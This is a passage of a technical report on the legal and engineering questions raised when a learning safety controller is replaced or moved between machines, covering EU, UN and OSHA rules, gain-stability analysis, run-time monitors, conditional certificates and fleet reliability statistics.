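The Machinery Regulation does not apply to a spare safety component that replaces an identical one and comes from the original machine's manufacturer. A blank learning component probably qualifies, because it is the same as the old one was when new. It is less clear whether a refurbished component that still contains a learned state qualifies, because the European Union does not define "identical". If a matching part number is enough to make two components identical, the exemption also covers a unit whose behaviour nobody has checked on the machine receiving it.

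This exemption does not cover a safety component from another manufacturer, who must take the component through the assessment for its category before selling it. The assessment establishes that the component meets the requirements, but the installer may still have to establish that it suits the machine.

The duties that come with installing a new controller in a machine depend on whether the installation is a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the machine's manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires further protective measures. These must be either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on a manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machinery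 assessed again.

This test is narrow. Suppose a replacement controller makes a robot arm overshoot by 25%, but the arm stays inside its existing fence. The risk to someone who enters for maintenance may have increased, but if no new protective measures are needed, the change is not a substantial modification. If the arm can now reach over the fence, and adding a protective device would mean altering the safety control system, the change counts as a substantial modification. The installer therefore can't tell which legal duties apply without knowing how the controller will behave on this machine.

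Distributors face a broader test, under which a distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product already on the market in a way that "might" affect compliance. A parts dealer that loaded a learned state into a safety component before selling it could therefore become the manufacturer, even if the change required no new guards.

### The EU's AI Act and product liability

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines substantial modification more widely for high-risk systems, and a change can count even if it requires no new guard. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

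Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plan and leaves the same question open. A provider may have documented how a blank controller will learn on its machine without considering what happens if someone moves the trained controller to another machine.

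Moving a frozen controller to a different type of plant could also be a substantial modification, if it changes the intended purpose. Under Article 25, whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must supply them with information. A maintenance company that fits a controller in a way its provider did not plan could therefore be responsible for the assessment.

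These duties will apply later than legislators first intended. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives the resulting date as 2 August 2028.

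The amending law also amends the Machinery Regulation, according to its full title as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The machinery provisions described above come from the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, which predates that amendment. Anyone fitting a learning controller to a machine would need to check both laws as amended.

The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation, not approval. It applies to products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026, including software. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers usually have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but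 not if it came from software that remained under their control.

More than one company may be liable for a replacement controller. If a machine's manufacturer authorised the integration of a defective component, the component's manufacturer can be liable alongside it. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendants do not comply. Companies therefore have a reason to keep copies of learned states, even where no approval rule requires it.

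### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in countries that have adopted it under a United Nations agreement on vehicle approval. A vehicle manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any type-approved system and record the result. If the update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one.

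The regulation also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, which represents all the software relevant to approval under one UN regulation. For steering, for example, it is the R79SWIN. The manufacturer changes the identifier when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, and keeps a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with data such as checksums for verifying them. Anyone with suitable equipment can read the identifier through the vehicle's diagnostic port.

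A workshop can use this system for a frozen controller much as an airline uses software part numbers, but, like part numbers, it doesn't track the changes a controller makes as it learns. The regulation treats an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, which can include changing configuration parameters. A controller that adjusts its own parameters receives no package, so the identifier and the register stay the same.

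An authority could still examine the controller's learning when it approves the steering system under the technical regulation for steering. Regulation 156 only governs how the manufacturer handles updates after that approval. Its duties apply only to the vehicle manufacturer, not to a company that sells a driving computer for owners to install.

### Process plants

In the United States, plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must follow Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers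 before starting up the changed part of the process.

OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind" from review, so a plant does not have to review every new pump seal. It defines the term as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". The definition does not mention part numbers or require the replacement to be identical, so whether a replacement is exempt depends on what the employer's specification contains.

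The specification for a conventional controller can include a few tuning constants, which a technician copies into the spare. A learning controller's specification could cover only the hardware, the code and the learning rule, in which case any learned state would satisfy it. It could instead list exact parameter values, but then only a copy of the old controller's learned state would comply, and the old controller itself would stop complying the next time it updated its parameters.

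A specification could instead state how the plant must respond, for example to within 10% of the target. On machine B in the toy example, a factory-fresh controller produces 80%, 88% and 92.8% of the target response on its first three commands, so it meets the specification only from the third. A used controller that learned θ = 1.25 on an equally worn machine meets it immediately. On machine A, the factory-fresh controller meets the specification and the used one does not. Under this specification, a unit with a different learned state can therefore be a replacement in kind, but nobody can tell whether it is one without knowing the condition of the plant.

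The employer writes the specification and decides whether the exemption applies, normally without OSHA's prior approval. A broad specification would avoid reviews but could allow a controller that is wrong for the plant. Treating any unit with an unknown learned state as a change would be safer. The review already has to consider how long a change will last, and the employer could use that requirement to set a learning period with closer supervision or lower operating limits.

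The specification matters even if nobody replaces or modifies the controller. If learning takes the original controller outside its specification, the employer arguably has a change that needs review, because the exemption covers only replacements.

### Comparing the requirements

The table compares what each set of rules requires in four replacement cases: a frozen controller from the same type of plant, a frozen controller from another type, a blank learning controller, and a learning controller with a state learned elsewhere. Where the rules do not address a case directly, the entry gives the most plausible reading.

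| Regime | Who must show what | How it applies to the four cases | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer shows in advance how it will keep planned changes safe and effective | Same type: the authorised version needs nothing new. Other type: a new intended use needs a new submission. Blank: the plan can cover the learning. Learned elsewhere: the plan would have to include the transfer | Moving a locally adapted device to another site or patient |
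| FDA insulin classes | The controller's manufacturer shows clinical performance and specifies suitable pumps and sensors | Same type, or blank: the unit can join any listed combination. Other type: unlisted uses or devices need new evidence. Learned elsewhere: no specific rule | Whether to erase or transfer what the controller learned from a patient |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer satisfies a notified body if the unit ensures a safety function and is self-evolving. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties | Same type, or blank: identical safety spares from the original manufacturer are exempt. Other type: possibly a substantial modification. Learned elsewhere: depends on the meaning of "identical" and on the new risk | Whether units with different learned states are identical |
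| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider documents planned learning. Anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider | Same type: no new assessment if nothing else changes. Other type: a new assessment if the purpose or compliance changes. Blank: exempt if the provider planned the learning. Learned elsewhere: exempt only if the plan extends to the transfer | Whether planned learning includes learning on another machine |
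| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody before installation. After an injury, the claimant must show a defect, with help from disclosure and presumptions | All four cases, if the product is within the directive's dates | Which learned states a company should keep |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle manufacturer shows that it controls updates and knows which ones affect approvals | Same type: the workshop can check the software version. Other type: may need an extension or new approval. Blank, or learned elsewhere: the identifier does not show the learned state | Parameters that change without an update |
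| OSHA 1910.119(l) | The employer determines whether the unit satisfies the design specification, and reviews the change if it does not | Same type: usually a replacement in kind. Other type: usually a change. Blank, or learned elsewhere: depends on the specification | Whether a specification must cover learned parameters |

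## Control theory: when a learned controller is safe on another plant

Many of these rules depend on how a replacement controller will behave on the machine that receives it, but they mostly leave others to determine that behavior. Engineers can sometimes calculate it using control theory, but they need to know what the controller has learned and how the new plant responds to commands.

### A learned gain on a different plant

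In the earlier toy example, the controller learned a constant command, and a unit from another machine gave a response that was too strong or too weak. Most real controllers use feedback, meaning they measure an error and send a command in proportion to it. A mismatch can then do more harm, because each command changes the error that determines the next command.

Let *y*(*k*) be the error at step *k*, *u*(*k*) the command, and *b* the strength of the actuator. The plant is

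*y*(*k*+1) = *y*(*k*) + *b*·*u*(*k*)

and the controller is *u*(*k*) = −*K*·*y*(*k*), where the gain *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts. Substituting the controller's equation into the plant's gives

*y*(*k*+1) = (1 − *bK*)·*y*(*k*)

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − *bK*. Suppose learning drives *K* to 1/*b*. This factor is then zero, and one step removes the whole error.

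A unit that has learned on a plant with *b* = 0.5 has *K* = 2. On a plant with *b* = 1.2, the factor becomes 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so every correction overshoots and leaves a larger error of the opposite sign. An initial error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, −2.74, 3.84 and −5.38, growing about fivefold in five steps.

The error shrinks only if 1 − *bK* lies between −1 and 1, which means that *bK* must lie between 0 and 2. Since the unit arrives with *K* = 1/*b*(old), the condition for a stable exchange is

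0 < *b*(new) < 2·*b*(old)

The new plant must respond less than twice as strongly as the old one. Here the limit is 1.0, and the new plant's value is 1.2, so it does not meet this condition.

A controller can be safe to move from one plant to another but unsafe to move the other way. A unit that learned on the stronger plant has *K* = 0.83, and on the weaker one it removes 42% of the error at each step, which is slow but stable. Swapping the controllers of these two machines would therefore make the weaker one sluggish and the stronger one unstable. The lower limit matters too, because a reversed connection makes *b* negative, and then no gain the unit could have learned is safe.

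The controller goes on learning after the exchange, so the instability may not last. Suppose it calculates the new *b* from each response and moves *K* a tenth of the way towards the new ideal at each step. The error then doubles within four steps and takes eight to fall below its starting size. If *K* moves half of the way each time, the error peaks at 1.4 times its starting size, and if it moves a twentieth of the way, the peak is 3.6 times. *K* converges on the ideal in all three cases, but the machine may be damaged first if it cannot tolerate the peak error.

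Fast learning looks better here partly because the example has no noise. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a controller that adapts quickly often oscillates rapidly, especially when its signals are noisy, and that engineers usually find the compromise between fast adaptation and smooth control by trial and error in simulation. No learning speed can prevent the first overshoot, because the controller has no evidence about the new plant until it has acted on it.

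### Limiting what the controller can learn

Suppose every plant in a fleet has *b* between 0.4 and 1.2. The ideal gains run from 0.83 to 2.5, and moving a controller from the weakest plant to the strongest would double the error at each step. Capping *K* at 1.5 prevents this because it keeps *bK* at or below 1.8. The table shows the factor by which each step multiplies the error.

| Where the unit learned | Gain it brings | On *b* = 0.4 | On *b* = 0.8 | On *b* = 1.2 |
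|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.4, no cap | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| *b* = 0.4, cap of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| *b* = 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| *b* = 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

With the cap, every exchange is stable, but the response is slower. Even a unit that learned on the weakest plant leaves 40% of the error there at each step, whereas without the cap it would remove all of the error in one step. The worst exchange is only weakly stable, because the error alternates in sign and takes 11 steps to fall below a tenth of its initial size.

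*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) suggests this kind of argument for a controller that adapts continuously. If engineers can prove that the system works for any values of the learned parameters, learning affects performance but not safety. The installer then needs to know only that the plant is within the assumed range, as with the limits on θ in the toy example. The cap in that example leaves a small margin, since a gain of 1.5 remains stable up to *b* = 1.33.

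An installer could check the plant by switching learning off, sending a small known command and measuring the change in the error. If a command of 0.1 changes the error by 0.12, *b* is 1.2. But if the measurement may be wrong by 0.02 either way, *b* could be anything from 1.0 to 1.4, and the system would be unstable at the top of that range. A larger command would give a more accurate estimate of *b* but move the machine further. On an aircraft, the effect of a control surface also depends on airspeed, so a test on the ground would measure the actuator but not the aircraft's response.

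A controller that does not learn, with *K* fixed at 1.25, at least halves the error at each step on every plant in this fleet. That is better than the capped learning controller does in its worst exchange, and not much worse than the learning controller eventually does on the weakest plant. Learning helps more on the strongest plant, and would help more in a fleet whose machines differed more. Jacklin reports that engineers generally prefer a non-adaptive controller if they can find one that performs acceptably. An owner who expects to exchange units has another reason to prefer one.

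Capping the gain works here because the plant stays where it is when left alone. In other plants, such as balancing robots and certain fighter aircraft, the error grows without control. If it grows by a factor *a* at each step, the factor with control is *a* − *bK*, and a gain can be too low as well as too high. With *a* = 1.5, only gains between 1.25 and 2.08 are safe on every plant in the fleet. With *a* = 2, the weakest plant needs a gain above 2.5 and the strongest needs one below 2.5, so no gain is safe on both. Limiting *K* then cannot make every exchange safe, because safety depends on the controller having learned the right value for its plant.

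A controller with several parameters may also be unsafe when it moves between values that are each safe. For example, suppose a system has two errors, *p* and *q*. Setting A turns (*p*, *q*) into (2*q*, 0), and setting B turns it into (0, 2*p*). Either setting alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the controller alternates between A and B, starting from (0, 1), the errors become (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), and go on doubling. A proof for a learning controller must therefore cover the changes between permitted values as well as the values themselves.

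### What a stability proof assumes

Engineers usually prove that larger systems are stable with Aleksandr Lyapunov's method. They look for a quantity *V*, calculated from the state of the system, that is positive whenever there is an error and never increases. The energy of a pendulum with friction is such a quantity. In the gain example, *V* = *y*² works because each step multiplies it by (1 − *bK*)², which is below 1 for every plant in the fleet and every positive gain up to the cap. Since the same *V* works for all these gains, the proof also covers a gain that changes at every step.

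For a linear system d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, *x* is a list of the system's variables and the matrix *A* describes how they affect one another. The usual choice is *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*. The system is stable if, for some positive-definite matrix *Q*, there is a positive-definite matrix *P* that satisfies

*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q*

The matrix *A* depends on the plant as well as the controller, so moving the controller to another plant changes *A*. Jacklin points out that if damage in flight means the aircraft no longer matches the model in the proof, the proof does not establish whether the controller is stable. Replacement raises the same problem, although the installer has time to measure the plant first.

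Jacklin also objects that such proofs guarantee eventual stability but not how fast learning converges. For example, all three learning rates above bring the error to zero, but only after very different peaks. In the FAA-sponsored study, Wilkinson and colleagues point to L1 adaptive control, a design method that they say separates robustness from the speed of adaptation, so that engineers can make learning fast without losing stability. Such a design would shorten the period after an exchange when the controller is wrong, provided that the new plant lay within the bounds assumed in the design.

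For conventional controllers, engineers also calculate a gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the system became unstable. In the gain example, a unit that has tuned itself to its plant has a margin of 2, so the new plant must respond less than twice as strongly as the old one. The margin would be useful to record with a spare. Jacklin objects that it has no meaning for a controller that keeps changing its gains, but accepts that engineers can calculate it in simulation for one state at a time. An examiner could therefore include it in the measurements made on a frozen copy of the learned state.

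A unit may also fail to learn on its new machine because nothing disturbs it. When *y* is zero, the command is zero, and the unit can't learn anything about *b* from the response. Adaptive controllers need persistent excitation, meaning enough variation in commands and responses to learn from, but a controller that works well removes that variation. A unit with *K* = 2 could run for a week on a quiet machine with *b* = 1.2 and still have the wrong gain when the first large disturbance arrived. Hours in service are therefore poor evidence that a unit has adapted. Engineers can add deliberate disturbances, which improve learning but make the control less steady.

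Long quiet periods can make a learned state worse. Jacklin explains that the changes in command become so small near the ideal setting that the learning algorithm may start fitting its parameters to measurement noise, and the parameters can then diverge.

Different learned values can give a unit the same good record on the old plant but make it behave differently on a new one. Jacklin gives the example of two accelerometers on a wing that measure the same acceleration. Suppose a controller combines their readings using weights that add up to 1. On the old aircraft the sensors agree, so the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the right answer. On an aircraft whose second sensor reads 10% high, these weights turn an acceleration of 1 into 1, 1.05 and 0.8 respectively.

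### Resetting or carrying over the learned state

In the gain example, the most cautious factory setting is *K* = 0.83, the ideal gain for the strongest plant. A reset unit never overshoots on any plant in the fleet and removes at least a third of the error at each step. A state copied from the failed unit gives the ideal gain at once, if the plant has not changed since. A state from another machine could set the gain anywhere between 0.83 and the cap. For this fleet, resetting is the better default because engineers have only one starting gain to analyse, and its worst effect is a slow response.

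That conclusion does not hold for plants that are unstable without control. With *a* = 1.5 and the factory gain of 0.83, the error on the weakest plant would grow by 17% per step until the unit learned a higher gain. A factory gain of 1.5 would stabilize every plant in the fleet, although the error on the weakest would shrink by only 10% per step. With *a* = 2, no single factory gain is safe for the whole fleet, so the safety argument also depends on copying the failed unit's state or measuring the plant before choosing a gain.

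The replacement must also interpret the copied state correctly, which it may not do if its software is newer. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) addresses a similar problem in drones that switch mission controllers in flight. A function sets the new controller's starting state from the old one's, and it must work for every state the old controller could be in. Users can also specify what must remain true during the switch.

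In one example from Zudaire and colleagues, a delivery drone must never fly between stations without a package, because it needs a minimum weight. When new delivery orders arrive in mid-flight, the software may delay the new plan until the drone can switch to it without flying empty. Zudaire and colleagues validated the approach in real and simulated flights. Their controllers choose among a finite number of actions and do not learn gains, but the requirement for a complete translation would also apply to learned states, because copying the numbers is not enough if the new software uses them differently.

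The new unit could instead learn before it takes control. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest this for controllers that engage only in an emergency, along with a "fader" that moves smoothly from the conventional controller to the adaptive one. A replacement could likewise estimate *b* while a conventional controller runs the machine, before using its own gain. This would avoid even the first overshoot, but it would require a second controller that already worked acceptably and enough machine activity to learn from.

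### Why testing cannot cover the learned states

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) says the civil approval process assumes that developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Wilkinson and colleagues examined what this would mean for an adaptive flight controller. By then, NASA had flown learning controllers on a research aircraft, the NF-15B, but no commercial aircraft used one.

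Wilkinson and colleagues had the most difficulty with testing. Learned parameters are real numbers, so even a limited range contains infinitely many values. Trying every combination of just 10 values for each of 20 parameters would take 10²⁰ runs. The tester also has to know the correct output, which is hard when the state has evolved through learning and nobody can observe it. They therefore want developers to rely more on mathematical analysis and simulation.

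They also concluded that their example controller was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs when it starts from the same state, including the same learned parameters. A copy of the learned state can therefore be used in place of the unit's learning history, and tests on the copy are repeatable, provided the copy includes everything that influences later updates, such as running averages.

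In 2016, two methods for testing ordinary software had no counterpart for learned states. One is to divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program handles in the same way, and test one member of each. The gain example is simple enough to work out the classes by hand. The error shrinks smoothly when *bK* is between 0 and 1, oscillates as it shrinks between 1 and 2, and grows above 2. But the class of a given gain depends on the plant, and Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no way to find the classes when there are many parameters.

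The other missing method is a way to measure test coverage. Testers of ordinary software record how much of the code their tests run. A learning controller runs the same code whatever its gain, so tests with *K* = 2 on the weaker plant could cover every line without revealing the instability on the stronger one.

The study sets five safety objectives for adaptive systems:

- Developers must ensure that the learning algorithm is stable and converges.
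- It must remain stable and keep converging in operation.
- It must control the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off must not cause a dangerous transient.
- It must not adapt to noise, or drift away from a good solution when there is little to learn from.

None of the five objectives mentions replacement, but replacing a unit can undermine all of them. The developer's proof depends on assumptions about the plant, such as linear behaviour, that may not hold on another machine. A unit with a state learned on a different machine also takes control abruptly, much like an adaptive function that has just been switched on. If that state drifted on a quiet machine, its faults carry over to the new one.

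Wilkinson and colleagues recommend confining each learned parameter to a known and verifiable range, with a fallback if it leaves that range. The fallback could be a fixed value in the middle of the range, but the jump to that value might be unsafe. If the example's range is 0.83 to 1.5, its midpoint is 1.17, and a unit at the cap that reverted to the midpoint would weaken its commands by 22% at once. The jump is harmless on this plant. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that it may be infeasible to establish either the range or the fallback when learning sets the control gains directly. Safety would then depend entirely on the analysis done before the controller entered service.

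### Monitors with a verified fallback

A run-time monitor does not require analysis of the learned state, because it responds to the machine's behaviour. Suppose the example machine is damaged if the error exceeds five times its initial size, and the fallback is the frozen controller with *K* = 1.25. The unit with *K* = 2 is installed on the plant with *b* = 1.2. If the monitor is set to trip at an error of 3, it trips on the fourth step, when the error reaches 3.84, and the fallback halves the error to 1.92 on the next step. If it is set to trip at 4, it does not trip until the fifth step, when the error reaches 5.38 and damages the machine.

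The trip level has to leave room for one more bad step. It can be at most 5/1.4, or about 3.6, for this unit and at most 2.5 for an uncapped unit with *K* = 2.5. The right trip level therefore depends on the plant and on the worst gain a unit could have.

During installation, the installer needs to check the assumption that the fallback is stable on the new plant and can recover from any condition in which the monitor trips. A test could feed the monitor a simulated sensor reading to force the switch to the fallback, then measure the delay and the response. It would also have to confirm that the trip level is right for this machine.

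Rushby proposes monitoring the assumptions of the safety argument rather than waiting for a large error, which appears only after control has partly failed. The argument for a gain of 2 assumes that *b* is below 1. On the stronger plant, the first command of −2 changes the error by −2.4, so *b* is 1.2 and a monitor could reject the pairing after one step. Rushby acknowledges that some assumptions are harder to sense.

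A monitor can also trip when it should not. In 1997, protective software reset the flight displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 because it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. According to Rushby, the roll rate was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while recovering from a major upset. Limits copied from one type of machine to a more agile one could cause the same kind of failure, so an installer has to check for limits that are too tight as well as too loose.

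### Certificates with conditions

Engineers can also include the assumptions about the plant in the certificate. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, which state what a component guarantees and what its surroundings must provide for the guarantee to hold. Software can check these conditions when components are connected.

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a tractor and an implement that takes over the tractor's speed and steering. Farmers combine equipment from many manufacturers, so nobody could analyse every combination in advance. Instead, experts or an authorised body check each component's safety argument beforehand, and the machines check in the field that the conditions hold. Safe components can still form an unsafe system, so a certificate can also require run-time evidence, which may be any test with a yes-or-no result.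 *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) explains that one certificate can offer several guarantees with different demands.

A certificate for a unit with *K* = 1.5 could guarantee that the error at least halves at each step if *b* is between 0.33 and 1.0, and shrinks by at least 20% if *b* is no more than 1.2. The run-time evidence would be that *K* is still 1.5. A certificate for a unit with *K* = 2 would require *b* to be below 1.0, so the check would reject that unit for the stronger plant. This comes close to per-unit certification, because the conditions depend on what each unit has learned.

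The weak point is the information about the plant. A tractor has a computer that can report its properties, but a worn actuator does not, so someone has to measure *b*, record it for that installation and keep the record current. The installation test would read the unit's gain, measure *b* again and compare both with the certificate.

Industrial practice had not reached this point when *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig, 2021) described projects at Siemens. Every new trainset needed its own certification, even if it shared a platform with others. Engineers working on a central computer for cars wanted to requalify the system whenever someone added a function in the field, but could not yet do so.

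Recent research still depends on a correct model of the plant. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) presents a method for converting a proof about safe positions into time allowances that a controller can use in operation. The method evaluates the plant model entirely in advance, so the run-time check is fast. But if the controller were moved to a faster plant, it would still be using allowances calculated for the slower one, so the installer would have to confirm which model they came from.

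In *Planning to Stop* (2026), a certificate for a robot's planned movement applies to the actual movement only if the certificate's bounds are valid, the plan makes progress in a finite time, and the controller carries out the certified contract. The robot can also abort safely by braking, as long as the certificate covers the braking manoeuvre. A replacement controller could have the right certificate and still fail to carry out the contract on an arm with a heavier tool. A braking test with the heaviest load would show whether the robot can abort safely, but not whether it can complete its task.

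### Choosing among verified controllers

Another approach is to let the system select from controllers that engineers have already verified. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a model racing car. A neural network steers the car round a track, and earlier researchers had verified that it would avoid the walls. The network had not learned to handle pedestrians or other cars. Pearce and colleagues left the network unchanged and added controllers for braking, swerving and following, together with a manager that selects among them.

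The car drives normally until something comes within 1.2 units of its front. It returns to normal driving only after six consecutive readings above that distance, so one noisy reading cannot switch it back too early. The manager can also freeze a controller's internal state while the readings are unsuitable. For example, it suspends the controller that follows other cars when there is no car to follow. A workshop could use the same precaution to stop a learning controller from adapting to a test bench.

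For the fleet in the gain example, engineers could verify three fixed gains, using 2.0 for plants with *b* from 0.4 to 0.6, 1.38 for 0.6 to 0.85, and 0.98 for 0.85 to 1.2. Each gain removes at least 80% of the error at every step within its band. A unit then has to learn only which gain to use. An operator can list the three authorised states in advance and a technician can read which one is active, which ordinary learning doesn't allow.

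The selection can still be wrong for the new plant. A unit that arrives with a gain of 2.0 selected becomes unstable on the plant with *b* = 1.2, as before. The assumption to check is that the plant lies within the band for the selected gain. A technician could clear the selection when fitting the unit, measure *b* and confirm that the unit then chooses correctly. For the racing car, the corresponding assumption is that 1.2 units leave enough room to stop. A heavier car with the same brakes might need more, which could be checked by measuring its stopping distance.

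### Four types of adaptation

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) classifies adaptations by their effect on a system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. The classification depends on when someone shows the adapted behaviour to be safe and under which conditions, not on whether the system uses machine learning. The paper's example is a water heater that becomes hazardous if the outgoing water exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds.

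**Type 0** adaptations do not affect safety functions. The heater's controller may adapt freely if an independent monitor shuts a valve and cuts the power within two seconds of overheating. After the controller is replaced, the installer has to check that the monitor is still independent of the new controller and fast enough on this heater. The installer could test the speed by simulating an overheating signal and timing the response with a stopwatch.

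**Type I** adaptations affect safety, but engineers have shown that every possible setting is safe throughout the system's intended operating conditions. The heater might switch among ten such settings. The number of settings can also be infinite, so the capped gain counts as Type I for plants with *b* between 0.4 and 1.2. The installer only has to check that the new plant's *b* is in that range, and does not need to read the learned state.

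**Type II** settings are safe only under additional conditions. A heater in a northern town might measure only fast-flowing water below 2 °C and switch to an aggressive setting that is safe only for such water. If someone then moves the controller to a warmer town, the setting may be dangerous even though engineers verified it. Under Diemert and Weber's definition, each Type II adaptation can only tighten the conditions, so the controller cannot return to a more cautious setting by adapting. The installer has to read the active setting and check that the local water meets its conditions, or restore the original setting.

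**Type III** adaptations produce settings that nobody defined beforehand. The heater's controller might be a neural network that changes its own weights in service. The system tests new weights in simulation before using them, then monitors for warning signs. For example, if the water spends more than 60 seconds in an hour within 5% of the temperature limit, the system resets the controller. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty remains because the automated assessment is imperfect.

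On another heater, the simulations and the record of warning signs would still describe the old one. The installer would have to load a model of the new heater, rerun the simulations and clear the record. A short installation test could compare the model with the heater's measured response at a few temperatures and flow rates, but it could not show how the network would change later. Diemert and Weber have illustrated their classification only with the water heater, and they say it needs further validation on more complicated systems.

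## Statistics: what evidence from a fleet says about one unit

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned state suits a plant can still count the hours that controllers have run without failing. Usually, nearly all of those hours come from other units. Learning makes units differ, and the more they differ, the weaker those hours are as evidence about a replacement.

### Hours without failure

Suppose a unit fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*), so the higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ*T* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

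λ = 3/*T*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of a unit running for *T* hours without a failure would be less than 1 in 20.

The most quoted target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this figure is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The table shows how much failure-free running various targets require.

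| Target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 1,000 identical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli reached similar figures at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A program that handles one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth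 of a second, but a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an observer's prior beliefs. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Prior knowledge helps only if it is strong. Someone who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe before testing that the program is that reliable.

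Aviation's software standard sets no numerical limit on software errors and gives guidelines for good development practice instead. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Evidence about development is a weaker substitute for statistical evidence when the controller learns, because it does not cover what the unit learns in service.

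### Pooling the hours of many units

A fleet accumulates hours much faster than one unit. If 1,000 identical units each run for 3,000 hours in a year without failing, they total 3 million hours, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million hours. One unit's record alone gives a limit of one in a thousand hours.

Pooling operating hours is reasonable for frozen controllers on similar plants, because an hour on any of them tests the same program. Pooling also exposes rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fleet of 1,000 units running continuously would encounter each such fault about once every five years.

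Now suppose the units differ, so that one fails at a rate of one in a thousand per hour and the other 999 never fail. The chance that the whole fleet gets through the year without a failure is the chance that the bad unit does, which is e^(−3), or 5%. The average failure rate in this fleet is one in a million per hour, exactly the limit that the pooled hours gave, but the bad unit's rate is a thousand times higher.

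The same is true of any mixture. If *N* units with rates λ₁ to λ_N each run for *t* hours, the chance of no failures is

e^(−(λ₁ + … + λ_N)*t*)

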